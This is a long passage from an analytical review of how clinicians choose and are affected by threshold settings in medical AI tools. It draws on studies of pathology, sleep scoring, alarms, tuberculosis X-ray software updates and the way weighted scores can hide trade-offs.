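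Three participants hardly used the program. Of the other 29, 15 kept the setting at "highest" for more than half of the images and 10 kept it at "medium". One mostly used "high", one mostly used "low", and two had no clear preference. The 16 who mostly worked above "medium" apparently would rather reject false boxes than risk missing a mitosis, although some may have chosen "highest" because it sounded like the best setting.

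The main results don't compare accuracy between levels, so they don't show whether participants who chose "highest" did better. Even with that comparison, a difference could reflect who chose each level. A careful pathologist might choose "highest" and also find more mitoses without help. To measure the effect of the level, the researchers would have had to assign it at random. The experiment also had no group with a fixed level, so it can't show whether having the slider helped.

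The results give some reason to doubt that participants got the most out of the program. The program alone, at the threshold its developers had selected, found 74 of the 88 mitoses and made three false marks. The average participant using the program found about 72 and made roughly 15 false marks, so most would have done better by accepting the program's output at that threshold unchanged. The false boxes that a high setting adds may have contributed to this, but participants also repeated false marks they had made without the program.

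False boxes can mislead people as well as slow them down. In Gu and colleagues' study, when participants had been right without help and the program was wrong, they gave up their correct answer about a quarter of the time on average. This figure covers 25 participants, all of whom mostly used "highest" or "medium", and it includes mitoses the program missed as well as cells it marked wrongly. Still, a pathologist who chooses "highest" assuming that false boxes are easy to dismiss may be too optimistic.

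### Why pathologists may prefer a sensitive tool

An earlier study gives some of the reasons. *xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that helps pathologists grade meningiomas by searching for several signs of aggressive growth, including mitoses. Twelve pathology professionals, most of them residents, used it in online sessions. The program's thresholds were fixed, and the developers had set the one for mitoses at the value with the best F1 score.

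The participants said they would rather deal with false positives than false negatives. One said that if the program found every candidate, it would be easy to accept or reject each one, knowing nothing was missing. The researchers concluded that such a program should show too many candidates by default. However, the participants had not tried a more sensitive version, and some found the existing false positives confusing, so they might have felt differently after working with several times as many.

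Missing a mitosis can be serious because the tumour's grade depends on the count. Under the guideline the study used, a tumour with 4 to 19 mitoses in a defined area is grade II, and one with 20 or more is grade III. In one case, the program had found 19. The pathologist searched further, found five more and raised the grade to III. A false positive when the count is near 20 could lead to needless treatment, but only if the pathologist accepted it.

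The errors in the study also support the preference for sensitivity. Participants graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with the program, compared with 7 of 12 with an ordinary image viewer. In all three errors with the program, participants graded the tumour too low because they concentrated on what the program had marked and overlooked features it had missed. One admitted forgetting to look at the entire case. More sensitive thresholds might have prevented some of these errors, but they would also have given participants more boxes to concentrate on.

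One participant counted only "characteristic" mitoses and said that "other pathologists might have different thresholds". The researchers took this as a reason to make the program's threshold adjustable, but it could equally be a reason for caution. If two pathologists set the program to match their own habits, the program could reinforce their disagreement, and a borderline tumour might get a different grade depending on who examined it.

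### The work of correcting each kind of error

Half of the sleep scorers wanted fewer suggestions while the pathologists wanted more, perhaps partly because of how much work each kind of error takes to correct. Scorers normally read the whole recording anyway, so marking a missed arousal takes little extra effort once they have noticed it, while each false mark interrupts them. A pathologist has to search a huge image at high magnification to find a missed mitosis, but may need only a glance to dismiss a false box.

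A study of clinical coders fits this explanation. Coders, who are not clinicians, read patients' records and assign standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing and research. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a program that suggests codes and lets the coder adjust how confident it must be before suggesting one. With a lower threshold, the program misses fewer codes but makes more wrong suggestions. In interviews, coders tended to prefer a slightly lower threshold. The researchers think this may be because the coders did not fully trust the program and wanted more information, and because more suggestions would save them from searching. The standard list has around 68,000 diagnosis codes, so rejecting a wrong suggestion is probably much quicker than finding a missing code.

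The coding study can't show whether adjusting the threshold improved the work. Nine coders at a Chinese hospital each coded the same ten records, using the full program, a simpler version or no AI help. Those with the full program were more accurate than those with the simpler one, but the full program also highlighted relevant text and retrieved similar records. They were also slightly slower, which the researchers suggest may be because adjusting the controls took time. With only nine people split into three groups, any of these differences could also be due to differences between the individual coders.

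The consequences for the patient may also matter. One missed arousal in three hours of sleep changes the hourly rate by only a third of an arousal, while one missed mitosis can change a tumour's grade. The sleep scorers had also used a very sensitive program before giving their opinion, and the *xPath* participants had not. A study that gave the same people several thresholds on the same task could separate these explanations.

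### Do clinicians change the default?

In the mitosis experiment, at least 12 of the 29 participants (about four in ten) changed the slider from its default. The description of the slider doesn't mention its starting level, so some participants may never have moved it. If it started at "medium", that could explain all ten who mostly worked there. But even if it started at "highest", the most popular level, 12 participants mostly worked at another level and so must have moved it.

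This probably overstates what would happen in ordinary work. A tutorial had just shown the participants how to use the website, and they knew they were in a study. A busy pathologist who opens the same program every morning has less reason to experiment. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would change the level from case to case or choose one and keep it. Researchers could find out from a log of settings in routine use, especially if it also recorded the starting level and who made each change.

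The same participants used the other controls unevenly. Without being told to, eight of the 29 kept the boxes hidden more than three-quarters of the time and turned them on briefly for each image, which seems a sensible way to get a second opinion. Fourteen never opened any of the cards that explained why the program had marked a cell, and those who did open one looked at it for about four seconds on average. A control that immediately changes the screen may get much more use than one that offers more to read.

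In a new analysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, Mingels and Penders (2026) found that the clinicians wanted to know how to use a tool's output and act on it in their own work. The experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance measures. These findings are only indirect evidence of whether clinicians ask what a tool is designed to achieve, but they suggest that a clinician may not ask whether developers tuned a program to F1 or F2, and may well ask what to do when it flags a patient. A good answer would have to include how often such flags are wrong.

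Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians develop their own understanding of a tool by experimenting with it. Experimenting with a threshold would teach them more about false alarms than about misses. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, and said they had little support for dealing with a tool's errors. Some might therefore be reluctant to choose a threshold, because they could feel responsible for any case it missed, but the interviews did not test this.

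### When preferences and performance differ

Six of the eight sleep scorers preferred to have the program's suggestions from the start. Yet their arousal counts were closer to the hospital's when they scored the recording alone first and then used the program. With suggestions from the start, they undercounted by about 24 percentage points more. They used each method on different patients, so differences between the recordings may explain some of the gap. Scoring alone first also took about twice as long, so a busy laboratory could reasonably decide against it.

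People may misjudge how a program affects the time they take. Participants in the *xPath* study said that the program reduced their effort, but they spent an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds on each case with it, over a minute longer than with the ordinary viewer. One sleep scorer said that scoring went much faster when the program explained its suggestions. This was true when the suggestions were there from the start, but in the review sessions the scorer took about twice as long with explanations as without.

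Time was the main reason scorers gave for wanting a higher threshold. They may have been right that the false marks slowed them down, but the study used only one threshold, so it could not measure how much time a higher one would save. Before raising the threshold because of such complaints, a laboratory could have scorers work through similar recordings at two thresholds and compare the time they took and the arousals they missed.

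## Does having the choice lead to more appropriate use?

A clinician who can choose a tool's setting may like the tool more, use it more, rely on it more sensibly or make better decisions. Each of these outcomes can improve without the others. Experiments outside medicine suggest that some control can make people more satisfied with a tool and much more willing to use it. There is little evidence that having control helps them tell right advice from wrong.

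Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One doctor accepts them all and makes 20 mistakes. Another accepts 75 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. If this doctor decides correctly whenever they reject wrong advice, they make 10 mistakes, 5 from accepting wrong recommendations and 5 from rejecting right ones. The second doctor accepts less advice but relies on the tool more appropriately and makes better decisions. The first doctor would still score higher in a study that measured only acceptance.

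### An email assistant with a slider

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, measured people's acceptance of an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to a calendar. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the details by hand. The researchers recruited 400 online workers to handle 20 emails each and analysed the 325 who passed attention checks.

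Two versions of the assistant each handled half of the emails correctly. One missed two requests and raised eight false alarms, and the other missed eight and raised two. People preferred the version that missed fewer requests, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the one with fewer false alarms. Average acceptance, based on questions such as whether people would use the assistant or recommend it, was 5.65 out of 7 for the version that missed fewer requests and 5.12 for the other.

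Before starting, some participants saw a slider that ran from fewer detections to more. Others saw a statement that the assistant was 50% accurate, some examples of its decisions, a combination of these, or nothing. Among people who then used the version that missed more, acceptance fell during the task by 0.8 points for those who had seen nothing and by 0.2 for those who had seen only the slider. The slider made no clear difference for people who used the version that missed less.

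This is weak evidence for sliders. The study compared 18 people with the slider to 23 without, and the slider was not clearly better than the accuracy statement or the examples. The slider apparently didn't change the assistant, since the researchers had assigned each person to a version at random. So it seems to have made people more tolerant of the assistant's errors without reducing them. Taken together, the slider, the statement and the examples had no clear effect on how accurately people handled the emails or how long they took. The researchers did not report whether people became better at following correct highlights and ignoring wrong ones.

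The preference for the version that missed less is also harder to interpret because the published error counts imply that 7 of its 20 emails contained a request, compared with 13 of 20 in the other version. Its users therefore had two missed meetings to deal with, while the other group had eight, partly because more requests had arrived. Changing the threshold in a real tool affects which requests it flags, but not how many arrive.

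Kocielnik and colleagues think people preferred more detections because ignoring a needless highlight takes less effort than scheduling a missed meeting. This fits the views of the pathologists and clinical coders who preferred sensitive tools. The researchers add that in cancer screening, the consequences of each error matter more than the workload.

Participants also rated the version that missed less as 13 percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. They may have been right, because the scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meetings", which sounds like a question about sensitivity. The version that missed less had a sensitivity of 71%, compared with 38% for the other.

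### A little control goes a long way

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether letting people change an algorithm's output would make them more willing to use it. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

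Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment with 816 people online, how much they could adjust the predictions hardly affected whether they chose the model.

| Largest change allowed to each prediction | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
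| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made better predictions because more of them used it, and it predicted more accurately than they did. Their adjustments often made its predictions worse.

A third experiment, with 818 people, made this clearer by giving them no choice about the model in the first round. Those who had to use its predictions unchanged did about as well as those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and better than those who could change them freely. But people who could make changes were more satisfied, and 30% of them chose to use the model's predictions unchanged in the second round, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust them.

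Control therefore made participants like and accept the model more, and it improved their decisions when they would otherwise have rejected a good model. A hospital whose clinicians ignore an accurate tool might see a similar benefit. If they already use the tool, letting them modify its advice could make their decisions worse. However, the participants had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that larger adjustments may help when people know something important that the algorithm does not, as clinicians often do.

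These participants changed individual predictions but not the model's objective. The closest clinical equivalent is a doctor who overrides a recommendation for one patient. A standing strategy setting affects every patient, so a poor choice could do more harm. Still, if people can accept a model almost as readily when they may adjust its predictions by two percentiles as when they may adjust them by ten, a few presets within a narrow range might satisfy clinicians as much as a wide slider would.

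### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. One was a "popularity" slider that put the posts in random order. When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often took responsibility for the mismatch. If clinicians did the same, they might blame their choice of setting for a fault in the tool, and the fault could take longer to find.

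Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that included some of the original researchers, found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They analysed data from 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no setting, a working popularity slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The original study had found that satisfaction rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

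Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did were probably slightly more satisfied, because they felt more in control, but those who left it alone showed no sign of benefiting. In follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, people used the setting about 60% of the time, but the effect was still small. By contrast, in a preliminary study by Kocielnik and colleagues, 87% of participants moved the email assistant's slider, perhaps because it had a page almost to itself. So a setting in a menu may have little effect on clinicians' attitudes because few of them open it.

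*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to expect modest effects. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted. So a hospital that adds a slider can't count on it to gain clinicians' support. Even if clinicians say they like the slider, the hospital still has to check that it works.

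### Seeing what the control did

If people can see the effect of a control, they may trust the tool more. Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023) studied this in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, using a website that recommends maths exercises. They randomly assigned 76 Belgian pupils aged 12 to 17 to three groups and analysed data from 71. One group had no control over the exercises. Another could use a slider after each pair of exercises to ask for easier or harder ones. The third had the slider and saw a chart of how their answers and slider use had changed their estimated level. The table shows differences in average ratings on a seven-point scale.

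| | Effect of adding the slider | Further effect of adding the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, single question | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Trust, average of several measures | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| How transparent the website seemed | 0.29 | 0.74 |

All three effects of the chart were statistically significant, and none of the effects of the slider alone was. However, the researchers tested only for increases, which makes a significant result easier to find. The 0.40 increase in the broader measure of trust would not have been significant in a standard two-sided test.

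The chart may also have raised trust because most pupils' levels rose during the experiment, so most of them saw a line going up. The researchers suggest that this is why pupils with the chart rated the website as more benevolent. A chart for clinicians that included the cases a setting would miss might lower their trust, which could be an improvement if they had trusted the tool too much.

Ooge and colleagues measured how much pupils trusted the website, but not whether that trust was warranted. The pupils did seem to use the slider sensibly, often asking for harder exercises after doing well and rarely after doing badly. Their estimated levels rose faster than those of pupils without a slider, but mostly because they had raised the levels themselves. The remaining difference was not significant.

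### How the setting affects decisions

In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues measured appropriate reliance and decision quality as well as liking. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

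Each player judged 40 videos alone, practised on 40 with advice from a simulated AI, and then judged 40 more with its advice. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three versions of the AI, which were all right 75% of the time but made different kinds of error. The table's figures for the share of advice accepted come from the published agreement rates.

| | Balanced | Few false alarms | Few missed stalls |
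|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls the AI detected | 75% | 55% | 95% |
| Flowing vessels the AI recognised | 75% | 95% | 55% |
| Players' accuracy alone | 66% | 66% | 68% |
| Players' accuracy with the AI | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Right advice that players accepted | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong advice that players accepted | 44% | 52% | 32% |

The differences in accuracy between the versions could be due to chance, but players were clearly less likely to accept wrong advice from the version that missed few stalls than from the version that raised few false alarms. This is probably because players working alone recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls, so they were better at noticing when the AI wrongly flagged a flowing vessel than when it overlooked a stall.

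One setting can lead to more appropriate reliance than another even if the tool is equally accurate with both. The better setting is the one whose errors the user can recognise. For example, a radiologist who rarely mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour but sometimes overlooks a small tumour might do best with a sensitive setting.

The benefit also depended on the players' initial skill. With the AI's help, the 16 weakest players improved their accuracy from 51% to 67%, but they accepted almost two-thirds of its wrong advice and remained less accurate than the AI alone. The nine best accepted only a fifth of its wrong advice, and their accuracy stayed at 88%.

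Of the 33 players in between, 20 improved and 11 got worse. Those with the version that missed few stalls improved from 70% to 80%, while those with either of the other versions gained about four percentage points. This is encouraging for matching the setting to the user, but only eight of the 33 had the version that missed few stalls.

After using one of the two lopsided versions of the AI, 33 players answered a question about which error it made more often, and only nine were right. They had seen 80 of the AI's recommendations by then, and the researchers had told them the right answer after each of the first 40. Players who couldn't tell which errors the AI tended to make would probably have struggled to choose the version that suited them.

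Survey answers also gave an incomplete picture of how much the AI helped. Average accuracy rose by about seven points, but only 29% of the players who responded said they would use the AI if it were available.

The three versions were equally accurate only because half the videos showed a stall. In the ordinary game, about one video in five does. At that rate, the version that missed few stalls would be right 63% of the time, and the version that raised few false alarms 87%. A clinic looking for a rare disease therefore can't assume that the more sensitive setting would give its staff the same advantage.

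### What false alarms and misses do to trust

Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for attending to something else when there is no alert. This meaning of reliance is narrower than the one in "appropriate reliance". False alarms tend to reduce compliance, because people learn that alerts are often wrong. Misses tend to reduce reliance, because people learn that the system can miss problems, so they keep checking for themselves.

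A change of setting should therefore change how a clinician treats both alerts and their absence. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, moving from the more sensitive setting, A, to setting B raises the chance that a flagged patient is ill from 33% to 61%, and the chance that an unflagged patient is ill from 1.4% to 3.4%. A doctor who switches to B because of the false alarms should take each alert more seriously and be less reassured when there isn't one. A colleague who doesn't know about the switch could easily take alerts too lightly and be too reassured by their absence.

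Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied these effects in 24 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. An alert helped them spot these aircraft but was wrong about a quarter of the time. For 12 pilots, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in each set of 80 aircraft. For the other 12, it had a lower threshold and made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

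The pilots with the lower threshold detected dangerous aircraft much more accurately, and their error on the joystick task was about 11% smaller. They probably didn't have to watch the traffic display as closely while the alert was silent. But they responded to dangerous aircraft about a second later in some conditions, which fits the idea that false alarms make people slower to act.

The two groups were in separate experiments, and the researchers could not fully explain why detection improved so much. The conditions also favored the low threshold, because about half of the aircraft were dangerous and so around 70% of the alerts were correct even with the extra false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the results may not hold where dangerous events are rare and most alerts are false, as is common in hospitals.

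Later studies suggested that false alarms do more damage than this simple account implies. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) summarizes several experiments in which false alarms made people less confident in the tool both when it gave an alert and when it stayed silent, while misses made them less confident only when it stayed silent. Losing confidence in the tool's silence because of false alarms isn't logical, since a tool that raises many false alarms may miss very little. People may be concluding that the tool is poor overall.

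Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether the same thing happens when people can check for themselves. They showed 72 students a blurred picture for one second and asked whether it contained the number 3. The students also saw a warning system's assessment and could take a second look for a small penalty. The researchers told half of them that the task represented cancer screening, and the other half that it involved sorting two types of tissue.

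In the cancer version, students whose system raised many false alarms often took a second look after both alarms and silence, while those whose system missed many targets did so mainly after silence. This matches the earlier findings, but the statistical tests did not confirm that the type of system changed the balance between checking alarms and checking silence. The study did show that students checked more often when they thought the task was about cancer, especially if their system raised many false alarms.

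A clinician may be right to take a second look after a doubtful alert, but this takes time. A sensitive preset that makes staff recheck unflagged patients as well would save them much less work than its designers expected.

### Testing the choice itself

None of these experiments involved clinicians. Those that measured how a setting affected decisions assigned people a setting instead of letting them choose one. The closest comparisons between choosing and not choosing are the forecasting and computer security experiments described earlier, which gave mixed results.

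A choice of settings would probably make some clinicians more willing to use a tool, particularly those who would otherwise reject it. It is much less certain that they would use it more appropriately. A clinician who chose a sensitive setting might be more patient with false alarms because they know why the alarms occur. But they might also defend the tool's advice too readily because they helped to shape it.

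A randomised trial could test whether having the choice leads to more appropriate use by comparing three groups of clinicians on the same cases. A "choice" group would pick their own setting, and a "default" group would use the hospital's standard one. Each clinician in a "matched" group would be assigned the setting that someone in the choice group had picked. If the choice group did better than the matched group, the act of choosing would have helped. If both did equally well and better than the default group, the benefit would have come from the settings themselves.

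The researchers would need to include cases where the tool was wrong and record separately how often clinicians accepted right and wrong advice. They would also need to ask the clinicians beforehand how they weighed misses against false alarms. If the choice and matched groups did equally well, the hospital could get most of the benefit by improving its default, without asking every clinician to choose.

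## How can a setting hide the trade-off it makes?

Clinicians can judge a setting only if they know what it gives up, whether they chose it themselves or use their hospital's default. Simple arithmetic shows that a rare disease or a weighted score can hide the trade-off. Software updates can hide it too, and researchers have measured their effect in products on sale. Misleading names and forgotten settings can also hide it, though the evidence for this comes mainly from ventilators, alarms and aircraft. Clinicians may also obscure the trade-off themselves by adding their own caution to that of a cautious tool, or by trying settings until one agrees with them, but this is only an inference.

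### Names that mention only one harm

The name "safety-first" can refer to several harms, as the antibiotic examples showed, and it leaves out the harm that becomes more likely in exchange. "High sensitivity" is more informative because it identifies the error the tool avoids, but it still leaves out the false alarms. A reassuring name may also make the alternative hard to choose, because few doctors would want to explain to a family why they had turned "safety-first" off.

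Ventilators offer some evidence on how much names matter. *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the usability of transport ventilators* describes a test in which operators carried out tasks on portable ventilators from several manufacturers. One task was to turn on pressure support, a mode in which the machine strengthens breaths that the patient starts. All the operators knew the technique, but this task had the highest failure rate and accounted for about 42% of all errors. One manufacturer called the mode "SPONT", another "Spont-CPAP" and a third "CPAP + ASB". Most operators did not recognise the last two as the mode they wanted.

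A standard name is the obvious remedy, but it may help less while other manufacturers keep their own. An international standard already suggests a name, and one of the ventilators used it, yet most operators still chose a different mode on that machine. The researchers think that some were repeating what they had done on the other devices, since nobody had told them whether they had got the earlier tasks right. *Automatic detection of ventilatory modes during invasive mechanical ventilation* also attributes the different names for one mode to the lack of a standard.

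A better name for a strategy setting would mention both harms, such as "fewer missed polyps, more false alarms". The ventilator study didn't test such names, so the claim that they would lead to better choices is an inference. They would also leave out the size of the trade-off, as the manual's description of type A and type B does.

### The same setting when the disease is rarer

In the earlier comparison, setting A had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, while setting B had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. When one patient in ten was ill, A raised 6.75 more false alarms than B for each extra patient it found. Suppose a screening clinic uses the same two settings on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill.

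| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 495 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 4.3% | 12.4% |

A still finds 20 more ill patients than B, but it now raises 1,485 more false alarms, or about 74 for each extra patient. The label has not changed, and neither have the sensitivity and specificity. If π is the share of people who are ill, the number of extra false alarms for each extra patient found is

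0.75 × (1 − π) / π

so it climbs steeply as the disease becomes rarer. A doctor who thinks that one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms should choose A for the first group of patients and B for the second.

Something similar happens with software that rereads brain scans after a radiologist to point out bleeding the radiologist may have missed. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reviews two studies of this use. Radiologists would have had to look again at about 9 scans to correct one report in the first study, and at 157 in the second. The second program disagreed with radiologists less often, on 5% of scans compared with 10%, but it found missed bleeding in only 2 of 5,965 scans, while the first found it in 4 of 347. The studies used different software and patients, and both found very few missed bleeds, so the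 gap between 9 and 157 is very uncertain. Still, overlooked bleeding is much rarer than bleeding itself, so a hospital that looked only at how well the program detects bleeding would badly underestimate how many scans radiologists must recheck to correct one report.

Summary figures in reviews can hide the same effect. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, Luo and Wang (2026) combined 14 studies of software that checks photographs of the eye for macular degeneration serious enough to need a specialist. They conclude that the software has strong diagnostic utility, partly because a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 12. A positive result raises the probability of disease to 58% if one person in ten has it, but to only 11% if one in a hundred does.

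These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every clinic, which may be optimistic. In the studies that Luo and Wang combined, sensitivity was 94% in specialist centres and 88% in primary care. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a screening clinic would miss more cases and get more false alarms per case than we would expect from the published figures.

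The remedy is to recalculate each setting's results for the patients who will actually be tested. The experiments with engineering students suggest that this would solve only part of the problem. Predictive values helped the students adjust to the share of faulty products but did little to help them adjust to the cost of errors.

### Weights that never select the middle option

A slider can also hide an option. Suppose a tool scores each drug with the weighted sum from the earlier example, the percentage chance of working minus w times breadth, and the user sets w with a slider. The table shows three invented drugs.

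| | Chance that it works | Breadth | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 6/7 | Score at w = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad drug | 98% | 10 | **94.0** | **89.4** | 84.0 |
| Middle drug | 94% | 7 | 91.2 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Narrow drug | 92% | 3 | 90.8 | **89.4** | **87.8** |

The tool recommends the broad drug when w is below 6/7 and the narrow drug when w is above that. It never recommends the middle drug, which beats the narrow one only if w is below 0.5 and beats the broad one only if w is above 1.33. Yet neither of the other drugs is better than the middle drug on both counts, and a doctor could reasonably prefer it. A doctor who moved the slider from end to end would see the recommendation jump from the broadest drug to the narrowest, and might conclude that there was no compromise.

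A weighted sum with only positive weights never selects an option that another one beats on every count, according to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). But it has also been proven that no choice of weights will reach some of the options on a Pareto front. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls these options "unsupported" and notes that they can occur when a tool chooses from a discrete set, as it does with drugs. Engineers have known about the problem for decades, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) traces it to papers from 1985 and 1997. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme options, so they are risky when nobody knows the shape of the front in advance.

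The weighted sum does not select the middle drug because a mixture of the other two does better on average. If a hospital gave the broad drug to four of every seven patients and the narrow drug to the other three, the average breadth would be 7, the same as for the middle drug, and treatment would work in 95.4% of patients instead of 94%. A hospital might well care about these averages, but a doctor with one patient has to pick one drug.

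The result also depends on how the developers measured breadth. If they had given the middle drug a breadth of 5 instead of 7, the tool would have recommended it whenever w was between 0.8 and 1. Breadth has no natural unit, so the people who assign these numbers may decide, without noticing, whether the tool can ever recommend a particular drug.

Other rules can select the middle drug, such as a priority order that tolerates a loss of five percentage points or a 7% limit on the chance of failure. *On the Computation of the Efficient Frontier in Advanced Sparse Portfolio Optimization* (2025), which deals with the same problem in choosing investments, mentions another remedy, the weighted Tchebycheff method. In its simplest form, this method judges each option by its worst shortfall from the best available results, which here are a 98% chance of success and a breadth of 3. The broad drug falls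 short by 0 and 7, the middle drug by 4 and 4, and the narrow drug by 6 and 0. If one percentage point counts as much as one unit of breadth, the middle drug wins because its worst shortfall, 4, is the smallest. With suitable weights, the method can in theory select any option on the Pareto front. But doctors might not set those weights well, and a worst shortfall is probably harder to explain to them than a limit on the chance of failure.

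### Forgetting which setting is active

A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Aviation researchers began to study such errors closely as cockpits became more automated. In 1990, an airliner crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after the pilot unknowingly put it into a descent mode. The engines went to idle, and the crew discovered the error only about ten seconds before impact.

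Experienced users make these errors too. In a simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, 65% did not realize during an aborted take-off that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Some could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but had not used it at the time. Later in the flight, the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

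This last finding is worrying for strategy settings because the sign of a less sensitive setting is mainly what is missing from the screen. If a colleague has switched a polyp detector from its sensitive preset to the other one and the endoscopist doesn't know, the endoscopist sees fewer boxes, which looks the same as if the patient had a healthier bowel.

Hospitals have similar problems with simpler devices. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* includes a report of someone who misunderstood the operating mode of an unfamiliar syringe pump, even though all the information about drugs and rates was available. Intensive care staff often leave alarm limits at the manufacturer's presets or keep those from the previous shift, according to *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*. They adapt the limits mainly when a complication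 arises, the severity of the illness changes, or a patient arrives in the unit after a procedure. A limit that one nurse chose for good reasons can therefore stay in place after those reasons no longer apply. Clinicians would probably inherit the strategy settings of AI tools in the same way, though this evidence comes from alarms.

A tool could always show the active setting and the name of the person who chose it, or it could return to the default for each new patient. The first remedy relies on people looking at the display, which the pilots did not always do. The second prevents a forgotten setting from carrying over, but it also cancels settings that a department chose deliberately.

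Software can sometimes work out a ventilator's mode without relying on anyone's memory. *Automatic detection of ventilatory modes during invasive mechanical ventilation* tested a program that does this, because ventilators did not readily transmit their mode to decision support systems. The program identified the mode correctly in 433 of 486 hours of recordings from 73 patients, or 89%. An 11% error rate is too high for a label that staff would rely on. A decision support tool has direct access to its own setting, so its developers only have to display it and record it with each recommendation.

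### Software updates that change what a threshold means

A tuberculosis programme may spend months finding a suitable threshold for its X-ray software, and the next version may then score the same X-rays differently. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of CAD4TB, which gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 100. The study used X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The first two rows of the table show the results at a threshold of 40.

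| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases missed | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| People sent for a sputum test | 27% | 46% | 10% |
| Threshold needed to match a radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |

All three versions distinguished people with tuberculosis from those without it about equally well. But a programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would have missed three times as many cases, while cutting sputum tests by more than three-quarters. Laboratory staff would have noticed the lighter workload and might have welcomed the update. Every version could have missed more cases than were counted, because only people with symptoms or a version 5 score above 25 were eligible for a sputum test.

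A programme that keeps its old threshold after a software update can miss more cases, even when the new version is clearly better. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested CAD4TB on 12,890 X-rays from Bangladesh. Version 7 was much more accurate overall than version 6, but at a threshold of 60, sensitivity fell from 92% to 88%. To keep sensitivity at 90%, a programme would have had to lower the threshold from 62 to 50. For a competing product, qXR, the threshold for 90% sensitivity hardly moved, from 61 to 60. So users can't tell from an update alone how much the threshold will shift.

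The shift can also go the other way. Codlin, Vo and colleagues tested two versions of another tuberculosis program on X-rays from 2,708 people in Vietnam (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). The newer version gave higher scores. With the old threshold of 0.217, it would have found 17 more cases but required 570 more laboratory tests, an increase of 36%. A programme might find about 34 more tests for each extra case worthwhile if it had chosen that trade-off.

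Codlin and colleagues also tested the remedy by raising the newer version's threshold to 0.480. The newer version then found exactly as many cases as the old one had, with only 4% more tests. They chose and checked the new threshold on the same X-rays, so a programme that reset its threshold on past patients might not match the old results so closely on new ones. A programme may also need more than one new threshold, because *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that suitable thresholds differed between patient groups as well as between versions.

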